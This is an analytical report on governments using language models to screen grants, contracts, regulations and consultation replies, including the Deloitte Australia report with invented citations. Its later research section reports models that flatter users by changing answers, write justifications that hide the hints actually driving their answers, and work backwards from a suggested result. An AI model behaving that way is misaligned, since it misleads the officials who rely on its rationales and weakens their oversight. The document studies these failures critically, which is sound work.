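The states' case in Massachusetts, decided on 17 July 2026, concerned the priorities clause that the form letters had relied on. Higher Ed Dive reports that the judge held that the administration has no authority to cancel existing grants for not matching the president's new policy priorities. The ruling affected billions of dollars, according to Gillies (2026) in *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants*.

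If the ruling stands, an agency cannot end an existing grant because its priorities have changed, even if a specialist has read the whole file and written a careful assessment. It would need another ground, such as a breach of the grant's terms, and the five agencies in *Thakur* admitted that there had been none.

An agency has more freedom when it decides which applications to fund, so the ruling gives it a reason to move its screening to that stage.

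### Where the health agencies use AI

The five agencies admitted in their statements that "in some cases" they used "artificial intelligence tools or software" to identify grants for review. This does not establish that any of the science agencies used a language model, because NEH was one of the five and the phrase could refer only to the use of ChatGPT there.

The evidence is clearer for the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of HHS that funds child welfare and oversees foster care. US agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, and in one of these ACF disclosed two tools for finding conflicts with the president's DEI orders, one in grants and the other in job descriptions. FedScoop reports that both tools were already in use and that their entries name Palantir, a data analysis company, as a vendor.

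A second company, Credal AI, helped to audit "existing grants and new grant applications", according to *HHS Is Using AI Tools From Palantir to Target 'DEI'*. The inventory describes an "AI-based" process in which the tool reads application files and produces "initial flags and priorities for discussion". As described, this is better than the NEH review, in which ChatGPT received only short descriptions.

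"AI-based" could describe several kinds of software. HHS appears not to have published the tool's instructions or the number of flags that staff rejected. Palantir received more than $35 million from HHS in the first year of Trump's second term, and none of the payment descriptions mention this work. FedScoop also found that HHS had marked only two of nearly 450 inventory entries as "high impact", the category that requires extra checks.

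NIH has a separate "computational text analysis tool", which one of its institutes maintains. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya ordered a review of all grants in August 2025 and wrote that there was no list of "banned words". Staff were later told to run new and existing awards through the tool unless they were the subject of a lawsuit, according to NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’*. An HHS spokesman did not answer when NOTUS asked whether the tool uses AI.

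When the tool flags an award, NIH staff must examine it themselves. They can renegotiate the project, for example by replacing "health equity" with a specific, measurable difference in health. They must terminate awards that are "fully out of alignment" and cannot be renegotiated. Research on a racial group may continue if there is a scientific reason for it, such as a disease being more common in that group.

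These instructions give reviewers more guidance than the term "DEI" alone, and one employee told NOTUS that a colleague had spent hours going through a single grant with the researcher. However, NIH withholds new funding until staff have dealt with the flag, so a false flag can delay a project's money even if a reviewer eventually rejects the flag.

Bhattacharya has defended the policy on scientific grounds, saying he did not want to fund politicised research with no chance of improving health (quoted in *Fact Check, Part 3*, a critical newsletter by 27unihted). That aim is reasonable, but searching for particular terms is a poor way to identify such research.

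In April 2026 Jenna Norton, an NIH employee on paid leave after criticising the administration, publicised a requirement that the text review find a grant "clean" before it receives funding. She listed "minority", "gender" and "lived experience" among the flagged terms. NIH told Government Executive that it relied on longstanding review processes, but did not say who makes the final decision on a flagged grant.

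| Agency | Tool | What it screens | Is it AI? | What happens to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Search tool and word list, 2025 | Existing grants | Unclear | No assessment of the individual grant |
| NIH | Keyword searches, 2025 | Existing grants | Unclear | No assessment of the individual grant |
| NIH | Text analysis tool, after August 2025 | New and existing awards | HHS did not say | Staff examine the award |
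| ACF | Grant review tool from Palantir and Credal AI | Existing grants and new applications | Yes | "Discussion", according to the inventory |

Screening grants by subject is not objectionable in itself. NIH began work in 2022 on a classifier that predicts whether a grant is related to HIV, according to HHS's inventory entry *HIV-related grant classifier tool*. If NIH uses the tool only to track its spending, a mistake would put a grant in the wrong category but would not affect the researcher's funding.

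### What a model adds to a word list

People affected by a word list can read it and object to particular entries. If "diversity" flags studies of leaves, one new rule can exempt every ecology grant, and anyone with the list and the grant texts can work out which other projects it will flag. Lin saw a pattern in the titles of the cancelled NSF grants a year before the agency explained its method.

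An agency loses much of this advantage if it does not record which term matched. NSF's tool also seems to have been more complicated than a fixed list, since the agency described it as developing "dynamic, semantic terms related to DEIA" (the "A" stands for accessibility). This suggests the software added words of similar meaning, which would make its results harder to predict.

Researchers who know which words are on a list can also avoid them. Words associated with diversity became 25 per cent less frequent in NIH grants between January 2024 and June 2025, according to BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined*. Researchers might have changed their subjects, or only their wording. NIH staff are instructed that renegotiating a project means more than "changing words", but a keyword search cannot detect whether anything else has changed.

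A language model is better than a keyword search at identifying what a grant is about. A current model would almost certainly recognise the leaf study as ecology from its title. It could also identify a study of why Black patients wait longer for kidney transplants as research on racial inequality, even if the application never used the word "equity". An agency lawfully searching for a clearly defined subject would probably make fewer mistakes with a model than with Cruz's list.

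It is hard to find out what the model counts as a match. Fox's one-line question to ChatGPT is much shorter than NSF's list and gives a researcher far less idea of which grants will fail. To discover ChatGPT's criterion, someone would have to run the question on many different grants and study the answers. They might have to repeat this when the supplier changed the model, even if the prompt stayed the same.

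A model can also make the same kind of mistake as a word search but make it harder to spot, as ChatGPT seems to have done with the whaling museum. If a spreadsheet shows the title of the leaf study beside the matched word "diversity", an official can see the mistake at a glance. An explanation that the study "promotes diversity in natural communities" would look more like the work of someone who had read the application, so the official would have to open the file to find the mistake.

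## Reviews in Australia, Britain and two American states

In most of the American federal cases, officials ran the model themselves. An Australian department instead paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review, and learned only after publication that Deloitte's staff had used language models to finish the text. The review cited books that do not exist and included a made-up quotation attributed to a judge.

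In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check the computer code of the Targeted Compliance Framework against the law and the department's policies. The framework automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pausing their payments. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, ran to 237 pages. The department was relying on the report to judge whether its penalties were lawful, though it did not cut a programme because of it.

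### What the department had agreed to

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom of information law. The firm had written a proposal naming the tools it wanted to use, the risks and the safeguards. The employment department assessed the proposal and agreed to let Deloitte analyse the code with a set of tools built on ChatGPT. The employment department held the licence, and the tools ran in its cloud account.

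Shortly before delivering its reports, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI system, for what the letter calls "publishing related tasks". Staff pasted in a summary of a court case and asked for a shorter one. They supplied draft citations with a list of sources, and asked the model to complete the citations in a set style. A model asked to complete a citation may supply a plausible title and page numbers even if the work does not exist. The source list should have made this less likely, but evidently did not prevent it.

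The department had not agreed to either task. A deputy secretary wrote in a letter of 8 September that the department had approved specific tools for analysing code (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). She added that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

| Task | Where the tool ran | Did the department agree beforehand? | Errors made public |
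|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the system's code | The department's cloud account | Yes | None |
| Shortening the summary of a court case | MyAssist ran on Deloitte's private cloud; ChatGPT's location not stated | No | Errors in the summary |
| Completing and formatting citations | MyAssist ran on Deloitte's private cloud; ChatGPT's location not stated | No | Invented and incorrect references |

The department had examined the use of AI that looked most important, but it had no chance to examine the other two uses, which sounded like clerical work but could change the report's account of the law. It also could not have discovered them from its own computer records if the staff used only Deloitte's systems.

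### How the errors came to light

The department checked some footnotes. On 1 July, three days before the final report, an official sent Deloitte twelve corrections, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Nine were for broken links and three for page numbers. But the references to invented books had no links, so checking links could not expose them.

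Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem because he knew the field. He told the Associated Press that he immediately noticed the title of a book supposedly by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, on a subject outside her usual work (Castanet, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*). Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

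A journalist sent the department a list of errors on 22 August. Deloitte replied that day that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the journalist asked about a passage on *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. Deloitte had quoted "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. The judge's name was Davies, and the orders contained neither those paragraphs nor the quoted words.

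According to the invented quotation, the government cannot lawfully reduce someone's entitlements on "an assumption unsupported by evidence". A reader who knew about robodebt might well have believed that the judge had said this. Rudge considered the false quotation more serious than the invented books, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department had obeyed the law.

It probably came from one of the two late tasks, but Deloitte has not published the prompts and answers that would settle this. The firm confirmed in its letter to the finance department that AI tools had caused citation errors. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) cites an unnamed source who said that an internal review had linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion about AI. Both explanations can be true, since someone chose to use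 the tool and someone missed its mistakes.

The department eventually checked each reference and marked more than 40 entries in the final report as needing review. Many had small errors, such as a wrong year or a misspelt name, but officials could not find about 20 of the works or provisions cited. One footnote cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which do not exist. Another attributed a speech to "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", apparently a combination of a judge named Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes.

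Natalie James, the department's secretary, told senators that "my people should not be checking a third-party provider's footnotes", according to The Nightly's *Disgraced CFMEU boss Zach Smith set to keep government-run industry forum slot*. She has a point, because a client that has to repeat a consultant's work gains little by hiring one. But checking a small sample would have been enough to reveal a problem. If officials could not trace 20 of the roughly 140 entries, a random sample of 20 would have included at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time, and looking up that many references might take an afternoon.

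The department's full check recorded whether each cited work existed and whether the details were right. It did not record whether the work supported the sentence that cited it, which someone can judge only by reading the work. Deloitte and the journalist already disagreed about this for a real article by Terry Carney, which Deloitte had cited under the wrong title. The journalist said that Carney's argument ran against the recommendation it was meant to support. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and defended its reading.

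### Corrections and a partial refund

Deloitte's first corrections also raised doubts. It had cited one of the invented books attributed to Crawford in six places, giving different page numbers. It proposed replacing all six citations with the same real chapter, by Crawford and two colleagues, without page numbers. It also proposed replacing an invented article attributed to Carolyn Adams, about choice and responsibility in social security, with a real one about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office.

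If Deloitte had taken the claims from particular works, it should have been able to name those works, although a writer can legitimately find a better source after publication. Rudge suspected that Deloitte had cited academics as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading them, and the substitutions make that suspicion harder to dismiss. An invented reference, like ChatGPT's rationales for the humanities grants, can look like the basis for a conclusion that was reached without it.

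In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte claimed that the department knew the cause of the errors. The deputy secretary replied that Deloitte had "at no point" told the department that generative AI was responsible. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte withdrew the claim on 12 September.

Deloitte also changed its account of its own checks. In the September letter it said that staff had reviewed the AI output as their training and company policy required, but had missed some errors. In an October letter (Deloitte, 2025), its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first account implies that Deloitte needed a stronger policy, and the second that it needed a way to detect when staff ignored the policy.

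The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, because that payment depended on a report of professional quality. Deloitte repaid it and kept nearly four-fifths of the fee. Greens senator Barbara Pocock (2025), whose party publicised the figure after a Senate hearing, wanted the firm to return the whole fee.

In December, the partner responsible was leaving Deloitte, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The finance department had written to every federal agency that had used Deloitte in the previous year, asking about the firm's work. It was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Officials said they might seek more money if they found a breach of the supplier code of conduct.

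### Whether the findings stood

Deloitte and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected report in October 2025, and both said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. The new version disclosed the use of AI to analyse the code, but Deloitte's letter listing the changes did not mention adding a disclosure about the citations or the court case. The department replaced that version on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

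Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations, because a model had done the core analysis and Deloitte had not disclosed this at first. Deloitte did leave the code analysis out of the first published report, but the department had agreed to the analysis in advance. The false citations are also weak evidence that the code analysis was wrong, since Deloitte produced them in a separate task at the end.

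Some outside evidence supports the report's general conclusion that the system had serious defects. Tadros and Karp report that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had found hundreds of payment suspensions unlawful. The Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* separately investigated automated cancellations, and James accepted all its recommendations in a letter released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. But an unlawful cancellation does not confirm any particular technical finding by Deloitte.

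Deloitte provided the assurance on those findings. It called its re-examination of the report an "independent review", although its own chief risk officer directed the work. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) carried an easily missed notice that the firm had not followed Australian auditing and assurance standards and so expressed no opinion under them. The published correspondence does not describe anyone outside Deloitte repeating any of the code analysis. The department had the code and the approved tools, so it could have asked its own engineers to repeat the analysis on a sample.

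### Sorting public comments in Britain

The British government has used a language model for the more limited job of sorting replies to public consultations, in which a government asks people what they think of a proposal before deciding. The model, part of a tool called Consult, reads the answers to a question and suggests a list of themes. Officials edit the list, and the model then assigns each answer to one or more of the approved themes. The government has published the software, so outsiders can examine the method.

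The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. More than 2,000 people and organisations replied, and the tool sorted their answers to six open questions. Because this was a first trial, Scottish officials also reviewed every response by hand. The British government said in May 2025 that the tool's sorting closely matched the officials' most of the time, and that the differences had very little effect on how the themes ranked.

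Comparing the results with human judgements on the whole set was a strong test, but a model can rank themes correctly and still miss many of the responses that mention a rare one. If 1,000 people mention safety and 20 mention a problem with one anaesthetic, the model could miss half of the 20 without changing the order of the themes, even if those ten were the only nurses who had replied. To judge the results, a reader would need to know the error rate for each theme, especially the rare ones, and whether the reviewers had seen the model's answers before giving their own.

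Checking every response also becomes impractical as consultations grow. The government later used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Reading each for one minute would take over 800 hours, or about five months of one person's working time. Officials can reasonably check a sample instead if they choose part of it at random and look separately for unusual submissions. The level of agreement measured on cosmetic procedures may differ for water, where the replies may be longer and more technical.

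A mistake by Consult can remove an objection from the summary that a minister reads, although it does not cancel anyone's funding. The person who made the objection is unlikely to find out. The favourable results come from the government that built the tool and hopes to save money with it. Its officials were well placed to judge the Scottish responses, but the evidence would be stronger if an outside team repeated the comparison on another consultation.

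### Shortening the rule book in Ohio and Virginia

Ohio began using software to review its regulations before ChatGPT was released. The tool, Deloitte's RegExplorer, searches the state's administrative code for outdated, repetitive or burdensome text, such as a requirement to file a form in person. State agencies decide what to do with the results, and they normally have to follow the state's rulemaking procedure to amend or repeal a rule.

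Jon Husted, then Ohio's lieutenant governor, credited the effort with removing more than two million words. The word count gives little idea of what changed, because an agency can delete a long duplicate of a federal standard without affecting anyone, or change a company's duties by deleting the word "not". The state also passed a law in 2022 requiring agencies to cut their regulatory restrictions by 30 per cent, counting words such as "shall" and "must". Agencies would have removed many provisions to meet that target even without the software, so its contribution is hard to isolate.

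Virginia's tool deals with a harder legal question, whether rules conflict with or go beyond a statute. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered a trial of AI to scan all the state's regulations and guidance for such rules, as well as for repetition and needlessly complicated language. Checking rules against statutes resembles SweetREX's task and carries the same risk of confusing rules that no statute requires with rules that no statute permits. Under the order, the tool identifies possible changes, and state agencies and the governor's regulatory office are responsible for the next steps.

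Youngkin announced the trial alongside figures showing that agencies had already streamlined more than a quarter of their regulatory requirements and cut nearly half the words in their guidance. Agencies made those reductions under an earlier order, so they are evidence of what officials could achieve without the new tool. To judge the tool's effect, Virginia would have to record which later changes began with a flag from the tool and how many flags staff rejected.

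No independent measurements of either tool's errors appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many useful rules the software marked for removal or how many outdated ones it missed.

### What separated the better-run reviews

The Scottish officials approved the categories before the model applied them, whereas Fox left DEI undefined. They also compared the model's answers with human readings of the same material, which neither Fox nor Lavingia is known to have done. In Ohio and Virginia, a state agency must usually go through a public procedure before a flagged rule loses its force. This gives people time to catch errors, but it works only if someone affected notices the proposal and the agency is willing to change its mind.

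The Australian department had negotiated the use of AI in more detail than most of the American agencies, but it still could not tell how Deloitte had produced part of the report. Besides a list of approved tools, the department needed a record of each task for which the firm had used a model and a check of the finished text against its sources.

The evidence of success is also less independent than the evidence of failure. An academic outside the Australian review exposed its false references, whereas the good results for Consult come from the British government. The claims for Ohio and Virginia come mainly from state officials and the companies that supply the software. These claims may be right, and the tasks chosen are often easier than deciding which grants to end. But savings in time or words do not measure how many useful rules an agency has deleted or how many objections it has overlooked.

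## What tests show about models as sorters and people as checkers

The Scottish Government checked a language model's sorting of public comments against its officials' own reading. No American agency is known to have published a similar check for the grants, contracts or regulations it was considering ending. The American reviews assumed that a model can sort documents reliably and that a person who looks at its output will notice its mistakes. Researchers have tested models on political texts, legal clauses and the stated purposes of private grants, and have measured how well people catch a model's mistakes.

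### From an undefined term to "Yes"

According to the exhibit list from ACLS, Justin Fox asked ChatGPT whether each of 1,162 grant descriptions related "at all" to DEI. A language model answers such a question by continuing the text. It turns each fragment of the prompt into a long list of numbers, then adjusts each list based on the surrounding fragments, so "inclusive" gets different numbers in a sentence about whales than in one about hiring. It then scores every possible next fragment and converts the scores into probabilities. Because Fox told ChatGPT to start its answer with "Yes." or "No.", those two words would have received nearly all the probability.

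*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) suggests thinking of a model used in this way as an "expanded logistic regression". Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that adds up weighted pieces of evidence and converts the total into a probability. With two possible answers, the conversion is:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". In an invented example, the probability of "Yes" is 98 per cent if d is 4 and 60 per cent if d is 0.4. A spreadsheet that records only the answer will usually show "Yes" in both rows.

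Fox did not define DEI, so the model relied on associations in its training text, where "DEI" presumably appears near words such as "inclusive", "community" and "race". These words in a grant description will tend to raise the score for "Yes", whether or not the project promotes DEI.

A written definition helps, but may not displace those associations. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), which tests models on political science concepts, warns that a model given detailed definitions may still rely on the general idea it acquired in training. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), Zixian He tested this by attaching category names to different definitions. The models then performed poorly, which suggests they were relying at least partly on the names.

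The words "at all" mean that even the weakest connection counts. Suppose specialists scored each grant from 0 to 10 for its connection with DEI. The cutoff might be 8 for a question about the grant's main purpose and 3 for a question about whether it "relates to" DEI. For "relates at all", the cutoff is just above 0. A model that followed this wording perfectly would still flag many grants that don't meet a narrower definition.

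Fox also gave the model no way to mark a description as too vague. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, included such an option when he classified the purposes of private grants to American universities. His written rules had one label for research, one for other purposes, and a third for texts that do not make clear which of the two applies, which suits a grant described only as "General support".

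### How a good catch rate produces a bad list

In an invented example, 20 per cent of 1,162 grants, or about 232, meet a written definition. A model catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the other 930, producing about 220 correct flags and 279 false ones. Only 44 per cent of the flags are correct, yet an official could truthfully report that the model had found 95 per cent of the grants that met the definition.

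The general formula, where p is the share of grants that meet the definition, c is the share of these that the model catches, and f is the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, is:

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The result depends heavily on how common the target is. The table keeps the catch rate at 95 per cent and changes the other two invented figures.

| Grants that meet the definition | Other grants wrongly flagged | Right flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
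|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 55 | 331 | 14% |
| 20% | 30% | 220 | 279 | 44% |
| 20% | 10% | 220 | 93 | 70% |
| 50% | 30% | 552 | 174 | 76% |

The 5 per cent row matters to anyone searching items that specialists have already sorted. Fox ran ChatGPT on grants that staff of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had rated "N/A", so few of them were likely to meet any definition the staff would have accepted. By the staff's ratings, every "Yes" wrongly flagged a grant. But the staff had no written definition either, so their ratings show only that ChatGPT disagreed with them, not how often it was wrong.

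In the main example, the model's "No" answers are much more reliable than its "Yes" answers. It answers "No" wrongly for 12 grants that meet the definition and correctly for 651 that do not, so about 98 per cent of its "No" answers are right. An agency could reasonably use such a model to decide which files to leave for later, but if it terminated every grant the model flagged, most of those terminations would be wrong.

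### How far labels change with the wording and the model

In the largest of these tests, *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how labelling errors affect researchers' conclusions. They gave 18 models 37 tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Using five to seven prompts per task, they collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing statements than Labour ones, first with human labels and then with the models' labels.

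The best models led to the wrong conclusion in about 31 per cent of cases, by missing a real difference, reversing its direction or finding one that did not exist. The smallest were wrong in about 50 per cent, hardly better than the 53 per cent from randomly assigned labels. A few wrong labels can change the result of a close statistical test, and some tasks with over 90 per cent accurate labels still produced many wrong conclusions, so these figures do not mean that a model would misjudge three grants in ten. However, Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the human readers disagreed, and an agency cannot remove its difficult files.

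Their result on deliberate choice is more worrying for a government review. Where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt found a false difference in 94.4 per cent of cases. Even with the seven best models, the figure was 69.7 per cent. An official who wants a longer list of cuts can try several reasonable prompts and keep whichever flags the most, and the file may show only the last prompt. At Veterans Affairs (VA), Sahil Lavingia revised his prompt after a colleague complained that it flagged too little, though he did publish the result.

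Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, isolated the effect of wording. He wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and had two models sort 500 questions by the kind of answer each called for, such as a person, a place or a number. He turned off the random choice among likely words. The accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranged from 54.6 to 80.8 per cent across the prompts. The best prompt told it to examine the meaning of the question, and the worst asked what kind of answer the person asking would expect.

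The models' answers varied less when Liu had them rate the truth of political claims. On the sorting task, taking the majority answer across ten prompts raised average accuracy by about 9 per cent and removed most of the variation. This is easy to do, but if none of the ten prompts defines DEI, the majority answer will be more consistent while the question remains vague.

Baumann and colleagues found that general features of a prompt, such as whether it was detailed or included examples, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation. They also saw large swings between paraphrases of the same prompt. These results can be consistent with Liu's, because a feature can make little difference on average while individual wordings still change many answers.

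More detailed rules can improve a model's labels without making it apply the rules as a person would. When Zixian He added definitions, examples and guidance on hard cases to a labelling task about political events, the average score of four models rose from 0.457 to 0.633, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false labels. But reversing the order of the rules changed 21.2 per cent of the answers on a set of 312 examples, which is probably more than a person would change.

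Koomullil's test is the closest of these to a grant review, although the money is private and nobody was deciding what to cancel. American foundations and charities report the purpose of each grant on their tax returns, often in a word or two. He used three language models and a simpler rule-based program to label 121,070 of these texts, which covered $126.4 billion in grants to colleges and universities. The three language models' labels differed for 20 per cent of the texts. The total for research grants ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion, depending on which of the four programs was used.

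Koomullil compared three models with people on a sample of 651 texts. All three models differed from the agreed human label on the same 3.8 per cent of texts, compared with the 0.2 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Models that learned from similar text seem to share some mistakes, so agreement between them is a weaker check than an agency might expect.

When many records share the same wording, a single mistake can affect all of them. In Koomullil's data, the one-word purpose "Education" appeared on 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion, so one label determined how all of them were classified. All the human and machine readers agreed that it did not mean research, but a wrong label on such a widely repeated text would matter more than hundreds of scattered errors. Government contracts also share a lot of standard text.

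### Does the model give the answer the user wants?

Judge McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have supplied reasons to end grants because Fox seemed to want them. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as changing a factual answer in response to the user's opinion. Earlier researchers linked it to a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and may prefer the agreeable ones.

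*SWAY* (2026) tests six models with questions worded to nudge them towards or away from a position. The models mostly agreed more with a position when the wording favoured it, in moral dilemmas, choices between two answers and open debates. One exception was Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, which leaned slightly against the wording in the debates. The wording had the strongest effect when models judged which answer was better, probably because those judgements are the most ambiguous. If so, wording may also easily sway answers to questions about an undefined term such as DEI.

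The examples in *SyPS* (2026) show that a model's answer can change when the facts barely do. In one, a user asked whether it was wrong to want payment for emotional labour. A model said yes when the question was neutral and no when the user seemed to be looking for support.

A user can also change a model's answers without expressing any opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten models, asked only "are you sure?", changed 46 per cent of their classifications on average. If an official asked that question only about the 663 "No" answers in the example above, a similar rate would add about 300 flags. An official who believed the list was too short could do this in good faith.

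In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that five models leaned towards "No" in English, so the results above don't necessarily mean that models tend to say yes. He had expected the models to lean towards "Yes", because people in surveys tend to agree with the statements they are given. He asked the models about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then as a yes-or-no question about the first label, with "No" standing for the second. All five chose the second label more often when it was expressed as "No". GPT-4o, the only OpenAI model tested, did so on 2,145 of 3,394 questions, up from 1,265. Four of the five also leaned towards "No" when he asked whether they disagreed with the first label, although "No" then meant accepting that label. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

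The yes-or-no format therefore probably did not inflate Fox's flags, and may have reduced them. His prompt also expressed no preference for either answer, so the tests on sycophancy give the judge's conjecture only modest support. The conjecture would be more plausible if he entered many descriptions in a single conversation, because the prompt would then have included his earlier requests. Lavingia's instructions were less neutral, since they listed the kinds of contract he considered "munchable" and corrected only missed flags. He could have measured the effect by rewriting the prompt to favour keeping contracts and counting how many answers changed.

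### A reason that comes after the answer

Fox's prompt put the answer before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer. Once the model has printed "Yes" or "No", the most likely next words are ones that justify whichever answer it printed.

The explanation may still include something that affected the answer. When ChatGPT flagged the whaling museum's grant for its "inclusive" exhibits, that word could plausibly have affected the answer. A reviewer could test this by deleting "inclusive" from the description and asking again several times to see whether the answer changes.

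When newer models write out their working before they answer, the working can influence the answer, but it does not always do so. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" to describe cases where the model's answer is settled before it writes the working. Its experiments replace the working with a row of dots, or with a misleading argument, and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same in both tests, it did not depend on the reasons given in the working.

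Other researchers test whether a model's stated reasons mention a hint planted in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the hint was a sentence such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose C, though they would often have chosen something else without the hint. They wrote justifications for C that almost never mentioned the hint. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. They examined its internal calculations and found that it had worked backwards from 4 to a middle step that would lead there.

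Models built to reason at length do better, but they still often fail to acknowledge the hints they use. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them were substantially more honest about hints than ordinary models, although the comparison covered only one kind of hint and one set of questions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites another experiment in which such models acknowledged using a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

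Hints are artificial, but models also leave influences unmentioned in decisions closer to an official's work. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models that screen job applicants, approve loans and decide university admissions for factors that shift the decision but don't appear in the written reasoning. It found such factors in the hiring task. In a grant review, the applicant's name or the ethnicity of the people studied could shift the decision in the same way, and officials would not learn this from reading the rationales.

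A rationale can accurately explain why a model flagged a grant and still be a bad reason to cancel it. Even if ChatGPT really did flag the Boston Pops tapes for "sharing valuable cultural heritage", that would not by itself justify cancelling the grant. Someone at the agency had to judge whether it did, but McMahon found no "meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense", in a passage quoted by SDNY Blog.

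### People who check a model's suggestions

Officials at VA and HUD answered criticism of their tools by pointing to human review. In the main example, a reviewer would have to find 279 false flags among 499. If she rejected half of the false flags and kept all the correct ones, about 39 per cent of the remaining flags would still be false.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check AI suggestions. They asked 2,784 Americans, recruited online, to compare suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions with tables in company reports. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers controlled them and knew which were wrong. They varied the quality of the first three suggestions, offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, and required some to correct any error they marked.

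Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more of the wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. People's attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than age or other personal characteristics. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts, who trusted the suggestions too much. If that holds for officials, the engineers who build a tool are a poor choice to check it.

The finding on corrections is directly relevant to SweetREX, HUD's tool for reviewing regulations, and to VA's contract review. Both reviews made objecting harder than agreeing, because staff had to write a justification to save a rule or a contract. The effect on officials may be smaller than in the experiment, whose participants had no expertise in emissions and little at stake.

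The evidence on time pressure is less settled. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people followed an AI system's suggestions more closely when they had less time to decide. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reports that earlier results conflict and may depend on the task. The deadline at VA mattered regardless of its psychological effect, because staff had under 11 hours for 1,049 contract actions and nobody could read that many contracts in that time.

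Experts also seem to resist bad suggestions better than many experiments imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The other four all used specialists doing tasks from their own field, and the studies that found bias among such specialists found much less of it. Similarly, Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, rejected several of ChatGPT's rationales once lawyers showed them to him one at a time.

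Whether explanations help depends on how easily the reviewer can check them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and others in which explanations reduced this over-reliance because checking the answer was easier than doing the task from scratch. SweetREX cited the statutory provisions it had relied on, so a lawyer could look them up. A rationale such as "aligned with DEI principles" gives the reviewer nothing to look up and may only make the flag more convincing.

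The same work found that people rely less on a suggestion if they make their own decision before seeing it. An agency could hide the model's answer until an officer has read the file and recorded a view. This takes longer than approving a list, but the agency could limit it to flagged files. Someone would also need to read some of the unflagged files, because a reviewer who sees only flagged files cannot find what the model missed.

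### Would a newer model solve the problem?

Many of these experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025, and Fox and Lavingia did their work in March 2025. Current models are much more capable, so Baumann's 31 per cent is a poor guide to how they would perform. They can also read far longer documents, so there would have been no need to truncate VA's contracts after the first few pages.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide the best recent test in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 14 published political science studies, drew 100 texts from each, and wrote rules for labelling one concept per study. The three, all doctoral students, labelled the texts separately, without discussing hard cases. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026, labelled the same texts. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect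 and 0 is the level expected by chance.

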